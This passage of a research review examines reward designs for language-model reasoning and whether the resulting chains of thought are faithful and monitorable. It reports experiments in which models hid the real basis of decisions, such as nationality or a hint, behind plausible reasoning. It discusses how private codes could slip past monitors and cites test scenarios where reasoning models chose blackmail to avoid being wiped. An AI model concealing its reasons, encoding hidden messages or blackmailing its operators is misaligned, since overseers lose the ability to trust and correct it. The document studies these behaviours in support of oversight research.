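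Here $x_{j+1}$ is the next token of the page, and $\bar p$ is the prediction of a slowly updated average of the same network. On average, this reward equals how much the thought reduces the ordinary pretraining loss. A Qwen3 base model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 30.3% on mathematics and science benchmarks. RLP raised this to 36.0%, while ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it to 30.9%. After identical further training, the RLP model still led by 42.5% to 39.9%.

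*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) uses a cruder reward, 1 if the model predicts the next token correctly after its reasoning and 0 otherwise. If a thought raises the correct token's probability from 0.01 to 0.3, the reward is still 0 in 70% of attempts. In all three methods, the model that writes the thought also makes the prediction, so a high reward shows only that the thought helps the model that wrote it.

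### Probability and log-probability as rewards

On questions with known answers, a program can reward reasoning for the probability of the reference answer or for its logarithm. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared the two using models with 3 billion parameters. The models could see the question throughout. For a question $q$ with reference answer $a^*$, the rewards for reasoning $z$ are

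$$R_{\text{prob}} = \pi_\theta(a^* \mid q, z), \qquad R_{\text{log}} = \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid q, z)$$

In both cases, the program subtracts a baseline, which is the average reward of the other reasoning texts for the same question.

If only an exact match counts as right, the probability equals the average right-or-wrong reward over an unlimited number of sampled answers. Using it as the reward therefore keeps the same goal with less noise. Using its logarithm changes the goal by giving much more weight to unlikely answers.

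The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts the reference answer, and a perfect prediction scores 1. The last row shows results for a model trained to write the reference answer without any reasoning.

| Training | MATH, likeliest answer (% right) | MATH, sampled answer (% right) | MATH, perplexity | Proofs, perplexity | Proofs, reasoning length in tokens |
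|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 10.8 | 67.3 | 3.62 | 474 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.9 | – | – |
| Probability | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.1 | 3.62 | 470 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.2 | 3.04 | 9 |
| Imitation, no reasoning | 14.4 | 10.0 | 2.6 | 3.04 | 5 |

On MATH, models trained with the three rewards did about equally well when they gave their most likely answer. The model trained with the log-probability reward did worse when it sampled its answers, because it had learned to give some probability to every plausible answer. This also explains its low perplexity, since the logarithm heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The other two rewards are almost the same whether the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 or zero.

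On long proofs, the plain probability gave the model nothing to learn from. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, and no reasoning text changes that noticeably. The log-probability, about −69, can still improve, but the model improved it by cutting its reasoning from 474 tokens to nine, about five of which were formatting. It then predicted proofs exactly as well as the model trained without reasoning.

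Kwiatkowski and colleagues have no complete explanation. At the start of training, shorter reasoning went with better predictions of the answer, which would push the model towards brevity. The update also trains the model to predict the answer directly, so the reward can rise without any help from the reasoning. Penalties that kept the reasoning long made the results worse. The researchers note that another team eventually beat imitation on long answers with a related reward, after training roughly ten times as long. Still, the proofs show that rewarding text for making the answer likely does not guarantee that the text is informative if the reader can do without it.

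### Hiding the question

In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) have a model read a question and write a reasoning text of limited length, at most 100 tokens on GSM8K. The same model then has to predict the answer from that text with the question hidden, so its prediction depends on the reasoning. The method is Markovian because the reasoning text acts as the state in a Markovian process, where the future depends only on the present state.

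For each question, the training program samples a group of reasoning texts from the model and one baseline text $z'$ from a frozen copy of the original model. The reward for a text $z$ is

$$R_\theta = \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid z) - \ln \pi'(a \mid z')$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi'$ is the frozen copy. The program standardizes the rewards within the group, as GRPO does, and makes the better texts more probable. It also adjusts the model directly to predict the answer better from its own text, and it penalizes texts that the frozen copy would find improbable.

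This reward combines two kinds of improvement, which we can separate by asking what the frozen copy would make of the new text:

$$R_\theta = \big[\ln \pi'(a \mid z) - \ln \pi'(a \mid z')\big] + \big[\ln \pi_\theta(a \mid z) - \ln \pi'(a \mid z)\big]$$

The first bracket measures how informative the new text is to a fixed reader, and the second measures how much the reader has learned. Suppose the frozen copy gives the answer a probability of 0.1 after the old text and 0.4 after the new text, and the trained model gives it 0.8 after the new text. The reward is $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$, of which 1.39 comes from better text and 0.69 from a better reader. The reader may have learned something harmless, such as the answer format, or it may have learned a convention that only it and the writer share.

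Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 19.6% to 57.1%. To measure how hiding the question affects accuracy, Viteri and colleagues also ran the same training with the question visible. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Before training | Trained, question visible | Trained, question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6 | 63.3 | 57.1 |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 18.0 | 43.3 | 42.3 |
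| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0 | 97.0 | 98.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 21.4 | 68.7 | 55.5 |

Hiding the question reduced performance only slightly, except on GSM8K and MMLU. In the addition task, the reasoning visibly improved. Before training, the model listed the numbers and stated a wrong total, and afterwards it added them one at a time.

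Viteri and colleagues then damaged the reasoning texts by deleting tokens, replacing characters or digits, and cutting text from either end, and measured how much worse the predictions became. Models trained with the question hidden usually lost more accuracy than those trained with it visible. The extra loss was 25.0 points on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU. On the addition task, the models trained with it hidden lost 1.5 points less.

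These tests confirm that the reader relies on the reasoning text, but the set-up makes that almost inevitable. When the reasoning is damaged, one reader can still use the question, while the other has only the damaged text. The difference between their results therefore doesn't show that the reasoning is better.

Reliance on the text doesn't guarantee that it contains reasoning either. In another experiment, the model read 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article, wrote a text of up to 50 tokens, and had to predict the article's next 100 tokens from that text. For an article about the town of Boones Mill in Virginia, the trained model mostly copied sentences from the passage, including the unfinished last one. This earned a positive reward because the model could no longer see the article when making its predictions. Copying is less useful on multi-step arithmetic, where the model has to answer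 immediately after reading the text, with no room to work the problem out.

### Does transfer rule out private codes?

A writer and reader that train together could develop a private code that looks like ordinary text to everyone else. For example, the writer might learn to begin with "First" when the answer is even and "So" when it is odd. If a reader who knows the code is undecided between 2,500 and 2,501, the opening word doubles the probability of the right answer, a gain of 0.69 in natural log probability.

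Viteri and colleagues accept that such codes are possible in principle but argue that the penalty for improbable text discourages them. They also tested whether other models could use the reasoning. As Llama trained on GSM8K, its texts became more informative for Mistral 7B, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. They conclude that the texts express the reasoning in natural language, since GPT-2 could not decode a sophisticated hidden message.

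The test shows that the texts contain information that other models can use, but it doesn't show that they contain nothing else. If Llama added the parity code to a clear solution, GPT-2 would still benefit from the solution, and the gains of both readers would rise together during training. Llama would gain more than GPT-2 from a private code, but it would also gain more because it is a better reader. A fairer comparison would use a reader that is as capable as the trained model but has never trained with it, such as the frozen copy of Llama. A third model could also paraphrase the reasoning, which should destroy a code based on word choice and preserve the argument.

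Transfer to GPT-2 may also occur simply because GPT-2 copies the answer from the end of the text. Any reader that can copy a number could do this, however the writer found the answer. So the result is good evidence that Llama is not the only model that can use the text, but weaker evidence that other readers can follow the argument. Viteri and colleagues leave tests with human readers to future work.

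### Rewards from several listeners

Instead of testing transfer afterwards, a program can make it the reward. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, introduced such a method, called REMUL. A *speaker*, the model in training, answers a question with reasoning. The program cuts the reasoning after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and gives each prefix to three *listeners*, which are reasoning models from different families with about 14 billion parameters each. The listeners see the question and continue to an answer of their own. The reward counts how often they agree with the speaker:

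$$r_{\text{match}} = \sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \mathbb{1}\big[a_{ij} = a\big]$$

Here $a$ is the speaker's answer and $a_{ij}$ is listener $i$'s answer from prefix $j$. Each agreement counts as 1, so the maximum is 9. The listeners work like provers, except that the reward depends only on agreement, not on whether the answer is right. A separate round of training then teaches the speaker the right answers. It trains only on the answer tokens, to disturb the reasoning as little as possible.

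The table shows results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over four reasoning benchmarks. The third column comes from a test that adds a suggested answer to the question. It gives the percentage of changed answers that the model credits to the suggestion. The last column is a readability score from another language model.

| Training | Accuracy | Credits the suggestion | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 65.9 | 93.2 |
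| Right answers only | 54.0 | 63.6 | 91.1 |
| Listener agreement only | 48.1 | 69.9 | 94.7 |
| Both in one reward | 49.8 | 63.7 | 93.2 |
| REMUL | 53.0 | 68.4 | 94.1 |

Rewarding only right answers made the reasoning slightly harder to read, and rewarding only agreement made the answers less accurate. When the two rewards were added together, accuracy stopped improving during training. Training on each reward separately kept most of the gains from both.

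The reward itself may explain the drop in accuracy. The speaker can get the listeners to agree with it by choosing the answer they would have given anyway, since the program doesn't compare their answers with those they would give without the reasoning. The speaker could also state its answer early, so that the listeners only have to repeat it. But when Sivakumaran and colleagues cut the reasoning short and made the speaker answer at once, the REMUL model generally needed slightly more of its reasoning to answer correctly than the original model did, which is evidence against this second explanation.

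Sivakumaran and colleagues varied the listeners on two benchmarks, and the choice mattered on both. With three copies of the speaker as listeners, accuracy stayed about the same, but most of the gain in crediting the suggestion disappeared. With one listener picked at random, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model. This fits the idea that a model's own success is a poor guide to what other readers can use, but the differences are only a few points, and one of the benchmarks has 120 questions.

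### Why branch credit does not ensure informativeness

Ordinary branch credit measures only how much a step helps the policy, which also sees the question. Suppose a step is an abbreviation that raises the policy's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7 because the policy reliably follows it with the right method. Another model doesn't recognize the abbreviation, so its chance of success stays at 0.2. The step earns a credit of 0.3 even though it gives the other model no useful information.

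The reverse case, in which a line helps another reader but not the policy, may be more common. A line that spells out an intermediate result could raise another reader's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.6. If the policy gets the result right whether or not it writes the line, its own chance stays at 0.9 and the line earns no credit. The reward then does not favour keeping the line, and any pressure towards shorter responses will tend to remove it.

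No study in this area has measured how much the reasoning text of models trained with branch credit tells a reader. But exact branch credit has the same expected gradient as training on final answers, so evidence from models trained on outcomes is relevant. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open-weight reasoning models. They gave prefixes of the correct chains to two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, and measured how often the small models reached the right answer. They call this accuracy, averaged over all prefix lengths, *transfer utility*.

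The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh of 12 in transfer utility, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, also one of the more accurate models, came first. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, which probably overstates the pattern. The overall ranks of the 12 models give a correlation of only about −0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. The safer conclusion is that training a model to answer correctly doesn't reliably make its reasoning useful to weaker readers.

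Two checks support the measure. The ranking changed little when Roytburg and colleagues used only prefixes that did not yet contain the answer, so the measure doesn't simply reward chains that give the answer away early. The ranking also changed little with other readers, including a stronger one with 7 billion parameters. Longer chains were generally more useful, which suggests that training for brevity can make reasoning less useful to a reader. Similarly, *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that strong models can use the compact reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, one of the newest models, almost fully, but weaker ones sometimes miss an answer that the text already states.

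The step scores from the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter process reward model had almost no correlation with transfer utility. A step can be correct and still leave out what a weaker reader needs.

Transfer utility also has some bearing on oversight. Roytburg and colleagues had small models judge whether chains of thought were right. On MATH, these judges raised fewer false alarms about models with higher transfer utility. On graduate-level science questions, this relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for length, probably because the judges lacked the necessary knowledge. The study compares existing models, so it doesn't show that training for transfer utility would make reasoning easier to check. Roytburg and colleagues suggest trying this with a weaker model as the prover. The line with the intermediate result would then earn 0.4 instead of nothing, and the abbreviation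 would earn nothing instead of 0.3.

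## Why a helpful step need not be a faithful one

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the reasoning text reflects what determined the model's answer. A reasoning step can help the model that wrote it and every other reader without being faithful. Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a note that a professor favours option B. The model picks B because of the note but writes a textbook argument for B. Anyone who reads the argument can predict the answer, but can't tell that the model relied on the note.

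### Faithfulness, effect and monitorability

The table separates faithfulness from three properties that often accompany it.

| Property | Question | The argument for B |
|---|---|---|
| Causal effect | Would different text have led to a different answer? | Perhaps not, since the note alone may be enough |
| Informativeness | Does the text help a reader predict the answer? | Yes |
| Faithfulness | Does the text reflect what determined the answer? | No |
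| Monitorability | Can an observer detect that the model followed the note? | Probably not |

Researchers often test faithfulness by editing a chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, argues that this kind of dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient. The tests assume a simple causal diagram:

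$$\text{question} \rightarrow \text{reasoning text} \rightarrow \text{answer}$$

On an easy question, the model may settle the answer before it writes anything. The text and the answer then both report the same earlier computation:

$$\text{reasoning text} \leftarrow \text{internal computation} \rightarrow \text{answer}$$

The text can be accurate even if editing it doesn't change the answer. nostalgebraist compares the editing tests to an experimenter who takes over a person's voice, makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and returns control just before they name the language of Paris. Someone who then says "French" ignores the preceding words but isn't hiding anything. Even if the answer does depend on the text, the text may not be faithful. It could openly argue for the answer on one ground while its wording carries a hidden argument on another, and the answer could depend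 on the hidden argument.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a step is faithful only if the model's internal activations represent its content and that representation helps cause the output. A behaviour counts as monitorable only if a given monitor detects it more accurately than a simple baseline, so monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the text.

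In one case study, a model looked for security flaws in code. Suppressing an internal direction associated with identifying a flaw changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the stated step mattered. But a jury of three OpenAI models gave only 42% of the analyses exactly the right grade, even though it saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. Grading every analysis as correct would have scored 53%. So even reasoning that reflects the computation may be too hard for a monitor to judge.

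### An argument in four premises

Branch credit rewards steps for mattering, so it might seem to favour faithful reasoning. The argument needs four premises:

1. Branch credit measures a step's effect on success.
2. Training on this credit removes steps that have no effect.
3. A step that has an effect works through its stated meaning.
4. Whatever decides the answer appears in the text.

If all four premises were true, a trained model would write only steps that matter, each step would matter for the reason stated, and the text would leave out nothing important. The first premise is true with some qualifications, but the other three fail in many cases.

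### What the credit measures

Branching from a fixed prefix is a randomised experiment, so with enough branches the credit equals the step's true effect on success. However, a step that moves the model from one wrong answer to another gets no credit, even though it determines the model's answer.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured effects on the whole distribution of answers. They took 10 MATH problems that a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and generated one right and one wrong response to each. For every sentence, they sampled 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that began just before it. They compared the answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

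$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Here $q(a)$ is the share of continuations that end in answer $a$ when the sentence is present, and $p(a)$ is the share when a sentence with a different meaning replaces it. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same.

Leaving out replacements with the same meaning makes a large difference to a step's credit. Suppose the model writes a key idea 90% of the time, and succeeds in 90% of branches with the idea and 10% of branches without it. The value before the step is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, so the credit for the idea is only $0.9 - 0.82 = 0.08$. Comparing only with branches that lack the idea gives $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$.

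Sentences that set out a plan, or expressed doubt and went back, had larger effects than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. When Bogdan and colleagues made the model answer immediately after each sentence, calculations had the largest effects instead. A calculation changes the answer the model can give immediately, but an earlier plan may already have made that calculation inevitable. Branch credit should therefore tend to go to the plan, while a prover that answers immediately, as in MRT, should give more credit to the calculation. The average effects come from only 20 responses.

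### Steps that earn nothing

A step with no effect has an advantage of zero, so the policy gradient gives it a weight of zero and leaves its probability unchanged. Only a negative weight would make the step less likely. In the sum of the odd numbers, the remark about divisibility is not penalized as long as the model can still pair the numbers on the next line. It would get a negative weight only if it misled the model or used tokens the model needed to finish within the length limit.

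Current models write many steps that seem to have little causal effect on the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) measures this effect and calls steps with almost none decorative. About 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, were decorative. Across models, most decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but in some the model appeared to check its own work. A low score doesn't prove that a step's content is useless, since the same result may appear elsewhere in the chain.

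In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Biddulph (2025) compares such text to vestigial organs. On this view, much of a chain of thought is left over from training, and the model no longer uses it. Even text that gives the true reason for an answer may play no part in producing that answer, because the model can do the same work internally. Biddulph adds that if training removed everything the model didn't need, a model with an easy task would eventually write no reasoning at all, which nobody seems to expect.

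### The loan-approval experiment

Biddulph's main example comes from Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Do models say what they learn?*. They used GRPO to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to assess invented loan applications. Each application listed the applicant's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The model had to write an analysis and then recommend approval or rejection. They did not tell the model that the right answer was to approve every Canadian and reject every American.

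The model learned the rule within about 150 updates and followed it on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. It never gave nationality as a reason. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of responses, compared with 42.8% before training, and usually only when summarizing the application. Instead, it changed how it described the applicant's other details. One 65-year-old's expenses exceeded his income by $1,090, which the model called a minor concern when he was Canadian but described as financial strain with a high risk of default when he was American.

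At Biddulph's request, Arditi made the trained model give its recommendation without any analysis. It followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original instructions and 81.3% with instructions that asked only for a recommendation. Biddulph concludes that the reasoning is vestigial and blames the loss of accuracy on the unfamiliar format. But guessing would follow the rule half the time, so without the analysis the model kept only about half to two-thirds of its advantage over guessing.

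Another test suggests that the model did use its written reasoning. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses that did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, and kept the original reasoning. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, compared with 75% when the model could add to the reasoning before deciding.

These results are compatible because the model can get the decision from either the application or its own analysis. Without the analysis, it often still reads the nationality from the application. When the two conflict, it usually follows the analysis. One commenter suggested that the model first decides based on the nationality, then writes a rationalization and uses it as a reliable cache of the decision, because reading the decision there would be easier than finding one word in the application.

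Branch credit would probably not have made the reasoning more faithful. Suppose that early in training the model approves 50% of applicants overall, but 80% after it writes that a shortfall is minor. That sentence then has an advantage of +0.3 for a Canadian and −0.3 for an American, so the model learns to call shortfalls minor for Canadians and serious for Americans. An honest sentence about nationality might earn even more credit, but training can't reinforce a sentence that the model never samples. The sentences it does learn affect the decision roughly through their stated meaning, since a minor shortfall is a reason to approve. The text is still unfaithful because nationality determines which of these sentences the model writes.

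### Does training reward mere correlation?

Biddulph argues that models produce useless reasoning because training reinforces whatever text correlated with reward, whether or not it helped. Misleading correlations are easy to find across whole responses. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model that screens job applicants. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" goes with a rejection 99% of the time but has almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier text has already determined it.

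The policy gradient depends on a narrower correlation, between a step and success among responses with the same prefix. This correlation is causal because the model samples its next step at random. That holds on average even for GRPO, because its positive and negative weights on a remark that has no effect on success cancel over enough samples.

The loan experiments fit this account. Arditi and colleagues also tried rules based on other attributes. After training, the model tended to use the relevant attribute more in its reasoning if doing so had correlated with right answers before training, and less if the correlation had been negative. One rule approved only applicants whose expenses exceeded their income. The untrained model would treat a surplus as a reason to approve, so arguing from income would lead it to the wrong answer. The distracting text it learned to write instead steered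 it away from that conclusion without stating the right rule. Biddulph says this text does not help the model, but it did help compared with the argument the model would otherwise have made.

Useless text can still persist in a model's reasoning, or even become more common. With a limited number of samples, the random updates to a useless phrase's probability don't cancel exactly, so the probability drifts. Branch credit slows this drift by reducing the noise in the updates.

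Generalization has a similar effect, because the same parameters produce all of the model's text. If "Wait" often introduces a useful correction on hard problems, training may also make it more common on easy ones. It receives zero credit on the easy problems, so training on them does not make it less common.

A model can also keep writing a step after it stops being useful. Early in training, writing out a count might raise the chance of success from 50% to 90%, so the model learns to write it almost every time. Later, the model can do the count internally and succeeds 95% of the time with or without the line. The line then earns no credit, but the model still writes it. This case best fits the comparison with vestigial organs. Some tasks never need written reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that models can solve many reasoning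 tasks without it, so training can improve accuracy without shaping the text.

These causes are hard to tell apart in a released model. OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours* (2026), one commenter attributes this to drift, because nothing rewarded a humanlike style. Another reports that the extreme repetition came almost entirely from later safety training, although words had begun to change meaning before then. A third suggests that newer OpenAI models use odd wording because they were trained on o3's reasoning. nostalgebraist replies that no other company's models write anything so strange, which may mean that OpenAI trained o3 in an unusual way.

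### Help that does not come from the stated meaning

Every extra token gives the model another pass through its network, so text might help simply by providing more computation. If that were the only benefit, any filler would help as much, but nostalgebraist notes that a long row of dots does not normally help. Models can learn to benefit from dots only with special training, and dots can't carry an intermediate result from one stage of a calculation to the next. This supports the third premise for hard problems, because in a long calculation the model has to pass intermediate results through the words in some form.

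A step can help later branches through something other than its plain meaning. Arditi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Farquhar and colleagues in which a model rewrote a loan applicant's profile without mentioning nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten profile alone. The model learned to write favourable profiles for one nationality and unfavourable ones for the other. Branch credit would reward such a profile because the decision depends entirely on it, even though a reader would mistake it for a description of the applicant's finances.

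A step's wording can also influence the style of the steps that follow. A phrase such as "Let's be careful here" might raise the chance of success because careful solutions in the training data often contain it, even though it adds nothing to the argument.

Conversely, a stated reason may have almost no effect. Macar and colleagues used a test scenario in which an AI reads company emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the AI that afternoon. They collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and resampled 100 times from each sentence. Because the models often restated a removed idea later, the researchers kept resampling until it no longer came back, then compared the outcomes of responses with and without the idea.

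Sentences about the AI's own survival were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four attempts. Their effect on the outcome was a divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003, equivalent to a shift of two to four percentage points in an evenly balanced choice between two outcomes. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects.

This is good evidence that the sentences about survival had little effect, but weaker evidence of the same for the threat of being wiped, because every branch contained the same emails about the shutdown. If the models respond to those emails directly, the emails still influence them after a sentence about survival is removed. Macar and colleagues call the finding a null result and do not treat it as definitive.

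### What the model takes directly from the prompt

Branch credit has the same limitation because every branch shares the prompt. Suppose the prompt leaks the right answer, and the model succeeds 95% of the time whether or not it mentions the leak. Neither a sentence saying that the model used the leak nor an invented derivation would receive credit, so training would not favor the honest sentence.

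To measure the influence of a hint, a researcher has to change the prompt. Macar and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions and hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where the suggested answer was wrong:

1. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it.
2. The researchers kept 40 questions on which the hint made the suggested answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each, they picked a chain of thought that reached this answer without mentioning the hint.
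3. They cut the chain after each sentence and placed the opening part after the same question without the hint.
4. They sampled 100 continuations from each cut and counted how many gave the suggested answer.

The share usually rose gradually along the chain. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. For example, "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" and argue that it is genuine but biased reasoning. A monitor looking for a single lie might find none. Because the questions and chains were selected, the experiment shows how unmentioned hints can work, but not how common they are.

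The same pattern appeared when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants whose résumés differed only in the name. The names suggested a Black or White man or woman, and models almost never mention race or gender in their reasoning. Across eight résumés, the kinds of sentence the model wrote accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women and White men, and the result was statistically significant for five of them. This figure comes from a regression, so it may partly reflect sentences that only announce a decision the model has already made. Still, as in the loan experiment, much of the bias seems to affect decisions through text that doesn't mention it.

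The fourth premise is most plausible when the model can't reach the answer without writing down intermediate results. The miscount of 50 pairs appears in the text because the model later multiplies by it. But a hint or a nationality takes so little computation to use that it can influence every sentence without being mentioned.

### Length penalties

The obvious way to repair the second premise is to charge for length. If each token costs $c$ and a step has $\ell_i$ tokens, its credit becomes

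$$A_i - c\,\ell_i$$

provided the step doesn't change the length of what follows. At a cost of 0.0005 per token, an idle remark of 20 tokens earns −0.01 instead of zero, so training removes it. But a 20-token sentence that admits to using a hint has the same cost.

Biddulph accepts that a length penalty might leave only useful text, but he advises against one because it would reward the model for packing hidden meaning into fewer words. In the loan task, the penalty would probably leave no reasoning. A commenter expects a penalty to remove most vestigial text and cause only minor hidden encoding. Shorter texts also leave less room for hidden messages.

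The experiments disagree as well. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. They used three kinds of length pressure: a fixed limit, a target length stated in the prompt, and a reward for being shorter than other responses to the same problem. To measure faithfulness, they asked other models to predict the trained model's answer to a related question, with and without its reasoning on the original one. If the predictions are right with probability $a_{\text{no}}$ without the reasoning and $a_{\text{cot}}$ with it, the score is

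$$\frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

An improvement from 70% to 80% gives a score of 33%, because the reasoning removes a third of the errors. The score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, but length alone does not explain the pattern:

| Model and length pressure | Reasoning shortened by | Score before (%) | Score after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, stated target | about 70% | 38.4 | about 21 |
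| Qwen3-4B, compared with other responses | 75% | 32.7 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, compared with other responses | 65% | 29.8 | 33.1 |

Most of the drop in score came from models answering the same question less consistently. Across settings, the change in score correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency and only 0.46 with the change in length. For example, the original Olmo model predicted diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level, and its explanations reflected this. After training with a medium target length, its explanations still named glucose as the main factor, but its predictions no longer followed glucose reliably, and its score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. The score therefore reflects both consistency and faithfulness, since an erratic model scores badly even if its text truthfully describes how it reached each answer.

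Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested monitorability by adding misleading cues to the prompt and checking whether a monitor that read only the reasoning could tell when a cue had changed the answer. When the cue was the user's own opinion, the monitor did almost as well after the reasoning was shortened by up to 70%. When the cue was a remark in a medical question, such as what most colleagues believe, the monitor's score usually fell only slightly, but at the shortest length target it fell by more than 0.2 on all three models, for instance from 0.87 to 0.62 on Qwen3-4B. Some models stopped mentioning the cue. Others mentioned it as confirmation of a medical argument, so the monitor had no reason to identify it as the cause of the answer.

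*Side effects of length penalty in RL* (2026) reports the opposite effect on faithfulness. Two researchers trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics problems, giving shorter correct answers a higher reward. They then added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where the model switched to the suggested answer. The more the penalty had shortened the model's mathematical reasoning, the more often its responses included a statement that it had relied on the hint. With the strongest penalty, about 59% of this increase remained after the researchers accounted for shorter responses being more faithful to begin with, and they could not explain why. The penalty also encouraged shortcuts. Qwen3-4B's accuracy at counting spelling mistakes in a long text fell from 94% to 84%, partly because the model had begun to check whole paragraphs instead of single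 words.

An earlier study, *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, found that length penalties reduce faithfulness, counting a response as faithful if it contained keywords such as "professor". *Side effects of length penalty in RL* largely reproduced those results with the keyword test, but faithfulness rose on the same models when a judge required the text to say that the answer depended on the hint. The keyword test counts a response as faithful even if it mentions the professor and then claims to reason independently. Differences in compression may explain some of the remaining disagreement with Lewis-Lim and colleagues, whose monitor's performance fell most on medical cues under the heaviest compression. In *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, shortening the reasoning beyond a certain point damaged the model's abilities.

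## Experiments that reward reasoning for affecting the answer

Branch credit rewards a step for raising the chance of a right answer. Several newer methods add a reward for text the answer depends on. One way to measure this dependence is to scramble the steps and see how much less likely the answer becomes. The methods' developers argue that training on final answers alone leaves reasoning unfaithful or hard to monitor. The evidence is stronger on monitorability than on faithfulness.

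### Faithfulness before and after reinforcement learning

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and legal decisions. Each model first solved a problem normally. Han and colleagues then inserted a flawed argument for a wrong answer, written in advance by OpenAI's o3, at the start of the model's reasoning, and the model continued from there. They counted only cases in which the planted argument contradicted the model's own reasoning.

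A model passes if it doesn't switch answers within either response without naming the flaw that justifies the switch, and if the planted argument changes either the conclusion of its reasoning or its final answer. The models passed in 50.3% of cases.

Han and colleagues compared published versions of two models from different stages to see what training contributes. The table gives the percentage of cases each version passed.

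| Stage | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3 | 65.9 |
| Fine-tuned on worked examples | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7 | – |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 46.3 | 50.9 |

Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning lowered the scores by 14 and 10 points. It made almost no difference when applied directly to the base version of MiMo, so outcome rewards don't always lower the scores.

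The score also penalizes models for recovering from mistakes. Suppose a model normally answers 2,500, reads a planted argument for 5,000, and still answers 2,500. If it doesn't mention the error, it fails for inconsistency. Under the published definition, it also fails if it points out the error, because its conclusion and answer are the same as before. Training on right answers should make models better at recovering from mistakes, which may explain some of the fall in the score. However, the most common failure was an unexplained switch, which is a problem for anyone who relies on the written reasoning.

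Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, draw the opposite conclusion about reinforcement learning. They deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and counted how often the answer changed. On GSM8K, deleting a sentence changed the answer 88% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini, 91% for a 32-billion-parameter R1 model, and 9% for GPT-5.4. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

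This comparison is weak because the smaller R1 models learned by imitating R1's responses and had no reinforcement learning of their own. The figures for o4-mini also look wrong. When it had to classify film reviews as positive or negative from a single sentence of its reasoning, it gave its original answer in 1.6% of cases, although guessing would match it about half the time. The altered prompts probably often produced no usable answer, which would count as a changed answer. Han and colleagues' comparison within model families is more informative, despite the flaw in their score.

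### Reasoning about the prompt while cheating for the reward

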